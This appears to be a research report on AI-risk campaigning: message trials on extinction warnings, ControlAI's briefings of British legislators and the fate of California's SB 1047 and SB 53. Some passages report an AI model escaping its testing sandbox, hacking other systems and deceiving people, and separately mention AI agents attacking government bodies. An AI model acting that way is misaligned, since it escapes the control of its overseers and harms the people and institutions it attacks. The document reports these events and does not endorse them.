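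The American researchers have a professional interest in the subject. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their jobs give them reasons to conclude that messaging matters and a public campaign is needed. They have less reason to play down extinction, which they regard as a real danger, so this particular result is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

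### Why extinction might be hard to act on

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which dates from the 1980s, reminders of death make people defend the beliefs they already hold. A warning that everyone will die could therefore make listeners cling to the view that everything is fine.

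People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Something that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months and a millionfold in twenty, but most people guess far less. Many warnings about superintelligence depend on AI systems speeding up their own improvement in this way, so the scenario can sound absurd to someone who expects steady change.

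The remaining barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives. A parent can, for example, imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot.

All three effects have support in other fields, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of them in warnings about AI. The idea that thoughts of death make people shut out a message is also hard to reconcile with the large review of frightening messages, mostly about health, which found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. The researchers' own results cast further doubt on it, because messages about AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic threat, did better than those on inequality and mental health. People have seen pictures of Hiroshima, so messages about extinction may be less effective because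 it seems unreal, rather than because it is too terrible to think about.

Focus groups in July and August 2026 had similar results. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script justified concern about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

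For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed environment for testing, and had hacked others and used deception in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because focus groups are small and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by adding an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. But an earlier experiment with short stories about AI risk, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, also supported using concrete detail.

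People may also believe the warning but see no point in signing. A petition seems a reasonable response to a polluting data centre but a feeble one to the end of humanity. Research on climate messages uses the term "response efficacy" for the belief that a recommended action will work, and extinction warnings may leave that belief weak. A trial could test this by adding the same account of what petitions have achieved to each warning. If the extinction warning then drew about as many signatures as the others, campaigners would have more to gain from explaining the remedy better than from warning about a different danger.

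### Whether extinction stories crowd out other harms

Some critics also object that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased hiring software. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three preregistered experiments on this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants different news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about a range of dangers.

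Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. The sample was large enough to make a sizeable distraction effect unlikely. However, the experiments measured concern after brief exposure. Extinction could still displace other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time, even if readers' concerns stay the same.

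The result means that campaigners can mention extinction without undermining their other arguments. Engagious recommends following the order of its most successful script, which began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described the escaped model, and only then raised the possibility of AI threatening humanity. It ended with specific policies, including federal testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis. Participants in the first round had already supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that only needs the public to agree with its policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

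### The case for leading with other harms

The LessWrong essay goes further and argues that extinction is the wrong way to start a public campaign. Its author accepts that the risk is serious. The argument has four premises:

1. AI companies lobby against rules while legislators are drafting them and after they pass, and strong rules will survive only if an organised public defends them.
2. Warnings about extinction move the fewest people to act.
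3. Harms to the environment, children and livelihoods move more of them.
4. The rules that people would win over those harms, such as independent testing and incident reporting, would also help to control the most dangerous systems.

The need for public pressure is plausible but hard to prove. The essay cites a well-known study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, in which the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. It argues that money has more influence than voters when few of them are paying attention, and that votes count for more once an issue becomes prominent. It admits that gun control doesn't fit this argument well, because years of prominent campaigning have failed to overcome organised opposition in Congress. AI is not yet a prominent issue. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents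 ranked it as a lesser problem than war, climate change, unemployment and mental health.

The claim that extinction moves the fewest people has the best support, since two very different studies found the same thing. The author also compares a London march of about 300 people in February 2026, which the extinction-focused group PauseAI helped to organise, with a petition against a Pennsylvania data centre that gathered over 1,800 signatures. This evidence is weaker because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. Many of the marchers also hadn't come because of extinction, since Transformer found people who were there about data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work.

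A few people may also respond strongly even when the average response is low. A campaign that needs volunteers for several years might do better with ten deeply worried people than with a hundred who sign once, but neither study followed participants long enough to tell. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they and others in AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They consider such people unusual, which is probably right, but small groups of unusual people have founded many movements.

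Other harms move more people, namely harm to the environment in Britain and, by people's own judgement, harm to jobs and children in the United States. The British index did not include harm to children separately, but the essay predicts that it would do well. The ranking of harms evidently changes with the news, as the essay also reports that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during a scandal over people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make fake nude images.

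The weakest step in the argument is the one from popular rules to rules that limit extreme risks, because a message that recruits the most people may recruit them for a different aim. Someone who joins a campaign over a data centre's water use has won if the company installs a better cooling system or builds in another county. A parent worried about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit. Neither outcome makes people less likely to lose control of a powerful model. The essay's author calls the overlap between the two kinds of rules the least proven part of the case, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans.

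Both works offer precedents for narrow concerns growing into broader ones. The essay describes how the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on social media, contributed to the Online Safety Act, which now covers much more than the content that harmed her. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". These successes were chosen in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the campaigns that stayed narrow. In 2025 Social Change Lab's director complained that resistance to particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, had so far remained scattered and local.

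Campaigners could reduce the problem by considering a harm's remedies as well as its score when they choose which harm to warn about. Environmental harm scored highest in Britain, but most of its remedies have little to do with how developers train and test their models, unless opponents stop enough data centres to slow AI development. Remedies for chatbots' harm to children are more relevant. For example, a law could require companies to test a chatbot before release and let outsiders check the results. That would create inspectors and procedures that a later law could extend to more dangerous abilities. Campaigners would still have to ask for such a law rather than settle for an age limit.

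The best opening also depends on the audience. None of these studies tested legislators, who can spend an hour with a briefing and whose job includes planning for unlikely disasters. The British group ControlAI has used extinction warnings to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The trials are a good reason to start with a nearer harm when collecting signatures from the general public, but not when meeting a member of parliament.

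### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

According to the essay, extinction warnings are losing influence, and the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked about it more. Polls from 2026 seem to show the opposite, but the questions were different.

| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Share concerned |
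|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, five countries, as the LessWrong essay reports it | Two years apart | Loss of control of AI | 67%, then 36% |
| Seismic and other polls, as Trippenbach and colleagues report them | 2023 to 2025 | Loss of control of AI | About 60%, holding steady |
| YouGov, Britain | Before September 2026 | AI eventually posing a threat to humanity | 75% |
| Quinnipiac, United States | September 2026 | AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% |

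The reported fall from 67% to 36% is doubtful even without comparing it to later polls. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, cite its June 2025 survey as evidence that concern was steady at around 60%. The essay describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which fits the same survey. Both figures could be correct if they come from different questions, for instance if 60% called themselves concerned and 36% picked loss of control from a list of worries. One survey cannot show a two-year decline, so the 67% would have to come from an earlier poll, perhaps with other wording or in other countries.

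For similar reasons, the autumn figure of 73% does not mean that concern has doubled since the 36% figure. Losing control of AI and dying because of it are different ideas, and Quinnipiac asked only what AI "could potentially" do. The British figure of 75%, from 1,287 adults, predates the warnings of September 2026, so that month's news alone does not explain high concern about a threat to humanity.

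Attention changed in September, when YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings, though the headline is about AI's impact in general rather than extinction. The British and American message tests both took place earlier, when most people had not heard of a real case of a model escaping control. If extinction warnings were less effective because people didn't believe them, they may work better now. Social Change Lab could find out by repeating its trial with the same texts and petition.

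## Writing to and meeting representatives: the ControlAI campaign in Britain

Warnings about extinction did badly with the general public, but ControlAI, a non-profit, has been using them with British legislators since late 2024. Its staff meet parliamentarians one at a time, tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to call publicly for binding rules. Citizens can also use its website to email their own representatives. ControlAI and its allies have published a lot about the campaign, but few of the figures come from independent sources.

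### How the briefings work

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's British briefings, described the first ones in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025). ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to strangers worked better than expected, but it required repeated follow-ups, because a message has to be near the top of a crowded inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry about the reminders, and some people were grateful for them. At the end of a meeting, García Martínez tried to ask which colleague might also be interested.

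Parliamentarians have little help with subjects like AI risk. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

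García Martínez starts with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, because a campaigner who opens by saying that AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot. Some parliamentarians assume that an AI system deceives people only if an engineer programmed it to. In the briefing, García Martínez explains that developers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and that even experts don't know how to prevent such deception.

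The next step is to ask the representative to support a four-sentence statement in public. Supporters endorse the experts' warning, agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI's own proposals go much further and include an independent regulator, licences for training any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a ban on superintelligence.

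García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a parliamentarian who interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Legislators, like their constituents, seem able to lack response efficacy. García Martínez has since tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

About one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians supported the statement. By May 2026 the rate had risen to 48.5%, according to an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. If both figures count people the same way and about 150 parliamentarians had received briefings by then, roughly six in ten of those briefed after the first 70 supported it.

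García Martínez attributes much of the change to the growing number of supporters. The first few took a risk by signing almost alone, but once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues. People introduced by a colleague are probably easier to persuade, so the higher rate does not mean that the briefing improved. Sexualised deepfakes and rapid progress in AI also made the subject harder to ignore. Both rates leave out parliamentarians who never agreed to a meeting.

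### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported more than 110 British supporters by January 2026. lgonza and a co-author counted 125 by 5 May. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A supporter's signature is on the record, but it falls short of a public promise to regulate AI, which only the government can make. On the five levels of result, the signatures count as attention.

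Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax opened the debate of 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its "helpful briefings". But ControlAI can't take credit for the whole debate. Fairfax had first spoken about the subject in the Lords in his twenties, and his question was about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. Baroness Bennett said she was sceptical about the hype over human-level AI and talked mainly about power cuts and floods.

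Lord Leong, replying for the government, said it preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers a free pass, and Leong answered that the government was still working out the best level at which to regulate. Debates of this kind end without a vote. In February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers had to discuss the subject, but they made no new commitments.

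The campaign first tried for a binding rule on 18 March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill about protecting essential services. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale.

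In early June, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* still listed no decision on the amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June. In July, Sobel used PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* to urge the Lords to take up the idea, which implies that it had not been added to the bill. If passed, the proposal would have put a rule in force, but it too had only drawn attention.

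On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, based on ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would prohibit developing such systems in Britain, restrict work that could lead to them and create criminal offences punishable by fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a global ban.

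Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach.

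Sobel's bill was a private member's bill, meaning an individual MP rather than the government proposed it. Such bills usually have little chance without government support, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted. The main obstacle is time, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves these bills 13 Fridays in a session. Twenty MPs who win a ballot have priority. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law but puts the bill behind the ballot winners' bills in the queue.

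The bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Bills near the back of the queue rarely get that debate, because discussion stops at 2.30pm. A clerk then reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can stop each one for the day by calling "Object". Westminster Brief records that this happened in 2025 to the Climate and Nature Bill, whose campaign has the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers, about twice as many supporters as ControlAI's statement has. Private members' bills ended hanging for murder in 1965 and widened access to abortion in 1967, but the governments of the day gave them extra time.

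Sobel accepted that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but he hoped it would force the government to face the problem. By that standard, the bill could be useful without becoming law, but only if it changed what ministers do.

### What the emails added

Most people will never brief a parliamentarian, so for them the results of the emails matter more. lgonza and their co-author report that ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to parliamentarians, and estimate that these directly produced 5 to 10 supporters. That works out at 1,000 to 2,000 emails per supporter. Miotti's larger total of more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people includes the United States.

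The British ratio doesn't mean that each email had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. If subscribers had spread 10,000 emails evenly over the 650 MPs, each MP would have received about 15 in more than a year, and around 1% of MPs would have signed because of them. That is very few emails for an MP, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a hundred people wrote to one undecided MP in the week before a vote.

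The emails look less inefficient when measured in hours. At five minutes each, 10,000 emails take about 830 hours, or between 80 and 170 hours per supporter gained. ControlAI had about three advisers working on Parliament for 16 months, or roughly 7,000 hours. If they recruited the other 115 or so supporters, each one took about 60 hours. The briefings alone took less time than that, because the advisers also worked on debates and the amendment. But ControlAI had to pay its advisers, while citizens wrote the emails in their spare time.

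The estimate of 5 to 10 supporters deserves caution. The evaluation discloses that some ControlAI staff helped to found Torchbearer Community, and that ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft. It is also hard to know which signatures the emails caused. If an MP received several emails, accepted a briefing and then signed, the signature would look like a result of the briefing. But the emails may have helped staff get that briefing, since García Martínez writes that constituents' messages made the issue more prominent. On the other hand, an MP who signed after an email might have signed anyway at a colleague's suggestion.

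The campaign's own figures are consistent with constituents having had a larger effect. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings had ended in support, they would account for only 78 of the 125 supporters. The other 47 or so would have signed without a meeting or before it began. Constituents may have persuaded more than ten of them, but emails from ControlAI's staff or conversations with colleagues could equally explain their support.

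### Research on contacting legislators

Researchers in the United States have studied contact with legislators more carefully. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices, has repeatedly asked staff what would influence an undecided member of Congress. In its surveys from the 2010s, more than nine in ten said that visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence, and about nine in ten said the same of individually written emails. Only about half said so of form emails. Staff may overstate constituents' influence, because few people who work for a politician want to say that voters don't matter.

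Experiments avoid that problem by checking how legislators vote. Daniel Bergan tested emails in New Hampshire during a campaign for a workplace smoking ban. Supporters of the ban emailed randomly chosen members of the state's House of Representatives, who were then about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for it than members who got no emails. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised support by about 12 points.

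Legislators may respond because they learn something about their voters. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted. But Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer later reported four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect.

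The New Hampshire result is probably too optimistic for Britain. A member of the New Hampshire House represents only a few thousand people and has no personal staff, so even a handful of emails is unusual. A British MP represents more than twenty times as many people and usually votes as the party instructs, though party managers rarely tell MPs whether to sign a statement. The successful American experiments also concerned specific bills about to come to a vote, whereas a general email about superintelligence gives an MP nothing to vote on.

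A constituent who wants to follow this research would write a short message in their own words, ask for one specific thing and include their address. The address matters because by convention MPs deal only with their own constituents. Constituents can also ask to meet their MP at a local surgery, a regular session for members of the public. ControlAI has local chapters for people who would rather not do this alone. ControlAI could test how well the emails work by randomly choosing which MPs its subscribers write to first.

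### Friends of the Earth and the Big Ask

At least once, British citizens have helped win a major law by writing to their MPs. The environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask with the singer Thom Yorke in May 2005, calling for a law that would bind governments to cut emissions every year. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a wider coalition, and 412 MPs (64%) signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. It became the Climate Change Act in November 2008, which took the campaign to the fourth level, a rule in force. The Act required Britain to cut emissions by at least 80% from their 1990 level by 2050 and set up an independent committee to check progress.

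The Big Ask also began with a bill that was unlikely to pass. MPs from the three main parties presented a version in 2005. It did not pass, but it gave letter-writers a specific text to ask their MPs to support. Sobel's bill could do the same for ControlAI.

Other factors besides the letters helped bring about the climate law. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005, wanted to show that his party had changed, and backed a climate bill the following year. A Labour government that did nothing would then have looked less green than the Conservatives. In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a government review concluding that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, who studied the climate policies of those years, stressed the competition between the parties. Without the letters, the law might have come later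 or been weaker, but nobody can say by how much. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, but cross-party support is different from party leaders competing to do more.

Dividing 200,000 letter-writers by 412 signatures gives about 485 people per signature, but this assumes that the letters produced every signature, so the result isn't comparable with ControlAI's figure of 1,000 to 2,000 emails per supporter. Calculated the same way, by dividing 10,000 emails by all 125 supporters, ControlAI's figure would be 80. Neither 485 nor 80 is a reliable guide to what one more letter would achieve.

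lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including the Big Ask, and concluded that it was among the fastest. That conclusion depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The table counts only MPs, using the figures in their evaluation.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
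| Zero Hour | The Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | A motion calling for a climate law | 412 | About 42 | 9.8 |

By this measure ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. ControlAI had a harder task in one respect, because its subject was new to most MPs, whereas 61% of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge started, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. What people signed also matters, since adding a name to a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little. With about three advisers, ControlAI achieved a respectable but not exceptional result.

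### Cheap signatures and a small AI industry

Sceptics can make a similar complaint about ControlAI's own statement. Its opening sentence only reports what experts have said, and the statement asks for regulation that the governing party had already promised in its manifesto. About half of the Westminster supporters are peers, who never face an election. An MP could sign, please a few constituents and do nothing more.

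The signatures were harder to get than this suggests. Staffers and MPs who saw an early draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Many signatories did more than sign. Some spoke in debates or sponsored the amendment. The letter of September 2026, which asked for an outright ban, had at least 70 signatories. If all of them were among the 93 Westminster supporters, about three-quarters of those supporters went on to make the stronger demand. Some may have been new, but either way dozens of parliamentarians asked for something that their government opposed.

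Most of the campaign's supporters don't make the decisions, which is a more worrying problem. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the main technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by nearly nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the meetings don't prove that the companies got their way. But a hundred supportive backbenchers may have less influence on a draft law than a few companies that see ministers every week.

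Another objection is that Britain has too little of the AI industry for its laws to matter. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a version of this argument at the Labour Party conference. Narayan said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model there, so he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought Narayan overstated the law, because a company that trains on other people's work without permission risks being sued but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

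Narayan's practical point is stronger than his legal one. A ban on something nobody in Britain can build would not change what any developer does. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese. ControlAI replies that a British law would be a step towards an international agreement. Britain also has some influence through its AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026.

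Other British rules have spread or lasted. In the January debate, Baroness Harding recalled the inquiry led by Mary Warnock in the 1980s, which set a 14-day limit on research on human embryos. That limit has stood for about 40 years, and other countries adopted similar ones. Britain produced only about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide when it passed the Climate Change Act, yet Denmark, Ireland and others later passed similar laws. These precedents are hopeful, but a country's emissions cuts do some good even if no others follow, while a ban on superintelligence would protect very few people unless the United States and China joined it.

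### Burnham's speech of November 2026

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants an international agreement on four points:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
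- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek this "Manchester Compact", and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. This is a public promise, the second level of result. He did not propose a ban on superintelligence or a new British law on frontier AI. The government promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it concerns whether the bill's rules should cover government services, not Sobel's emergency powers.

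Some evidence fits the idea that ControlAI influenced Burnham. In their letter of 11 September, the parliamentarians asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence, and at his party conference a few weeks later he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham took over. A prime minister who warns about losing control of AI is less likely to be ridiculed when more than a hundred parliamentarians have already given the same warning.

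But no public evidence shows that the campaign caused the speech. Burnham's office attributed his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and its announcement did not mention ControlAI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute had warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The week before, a cyberattack that appeared to involve AI had hit the work and pensions ministry. Earlier in the autumn, AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction.

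The order of events also suggests that these incidents mattered more than the signatures. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, but the government's position hardly changed in the months that followed. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July 2026 a minister answering a question on AI legislation was still talking about a bill to make regulation support growth. The tone changed after the attacks and warnings of the autumn. The campaign may still have contributed to that change, since politicians under sudden pressure tend to turn to proposals they have already heard.

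Burnham's advisers could say whether that happened, though they would have reasons to credit their own judgement. The compact may provide better evidence. Many people have asked for incident reports and independent checks, so including them would be weak evidence of ControlAI's influence. If the final text included a ban on superintelligence, which the government rejected in September, the case for its influence would be much stronger.

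## Advocacy groups and American AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Advocacy groups in the United States have got further than ControlAI, which has won speeches and signatures in Britain. They have reached the fourth level of result, a rule in force. California has had a law on frontier AI since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws are much weaker than the bill that started the campaign, and for most of this period technology companies and their allies in Washington have tried to stop states from making such laws.

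### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) grew partly out of conversations about AI. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, went to gatherings where researchers and activists discussed it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that relies mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill, adds that a friend of the blogger had visited a senator's office to explain AI risk. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out in the car what to say. Wiener was hearing similar arguments elsewhere, so the visit may have made no difference, but it took her only an afternoon.

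Professional staff did most of the work that followed. In California an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to write it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research non-profit, supplied technical knowledge. Encode Justice, founded by teenagers, brought in young people and later more than a hundred actors. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster for universities and start-ups, and the bill included one.

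The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, include a way to shut the model down and pay for an independent audit every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Unions, the National Organization for Women, Elon Musk and more than 120 employees of frontier developers supported it. Anthropic came to view it favorably after winning changes.

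Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) describes objections from people with less money at stake. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California argued that methods for testing AI were still at an early stage and that the bill neglected harms already happening, such as deepfakes. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worried that developers who publish models for anyone to modify could be liable when a stranger altered a model and caused harm, even if they had tested it properly. In Fortune (2024), the head of a start-up objected to "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards".

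Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, not by how people used them. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous.

The bill's supporters didn't believe Newsom. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody actually opposed SB 1047 for leaving out small models, and points to Ron Conway, an investor who helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The first claim is too strong. A year later the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made the same argument about small models against Wiener's next bill, though it wanted lighter rules, not broader ones. The story about Conway is plausible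 but comes from the losing side. Newsom also had reasons to hesitate that didn't depend on Conway, since California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Citizens were active mainly at the end of the SB 1047 campaign. The bill's coalition gave supporters a phone script and the menu options for reaching the governor's office. The sponsors counted over 4,000 callers in September and over 7,000 petition signatures in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Even if every caller lived in California, that was about one adult in 7,500. Accountable Tech ran the petition and describes it as global in *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), so some signatories could not vote for or against Newsom.

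The calls did not prevent the veto. They can't explain the bill's passage through the legislature either, because most came afterwards. Accountable Tech asked Californians to contact their Assembly members before the final vote, but this produced only hundreds of emails and dozens of calls to a chamber of 80 people. The sponsors' staff, the endorsements and Wiener's standing better explain the 34-vote margin.

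### SB 53, a year later

On the day of the veto, Newsom named experts to advise the state on AI. Astral Codex Ten expected nothing to come of it, partly because one of them, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had written against SB 1047. But the group Li helped lead published a report in June 2025 recommending more openness from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

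Encode (the new name of Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which ControlAI would require a licence. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and follow it;
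- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

All developers above the computing threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish certain employees for reporting serious risks.

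Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions Wiener dropped from the earlier bill, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits and fines linked to the cost of training. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators made further changes during 2025 to address opponents' concerns. They removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also added a clause barring California cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

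These concessions reduced the opposition but did not end it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Chamber of Progress warned that planning for every imaginable misuse would take money and staff away from start-ups. The letter discusses a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the final law does not use. A start-up that adapts an existing model would rarely come near the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the burden on small firms is a weak objection to SB 53 as signed, though it would be a stronger objection to a law with a lower threshold.

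In a letter included in the same analysis, the sponsors' side calls the new requirements minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. If so, SB 53 reached the fourth level of result but had little effect at the fifth, which is a change in developers' conduct. It does add a penalty for backsliding, since a company can now be fined for breaking its own published plan. For a company at the revenue threshold, though, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

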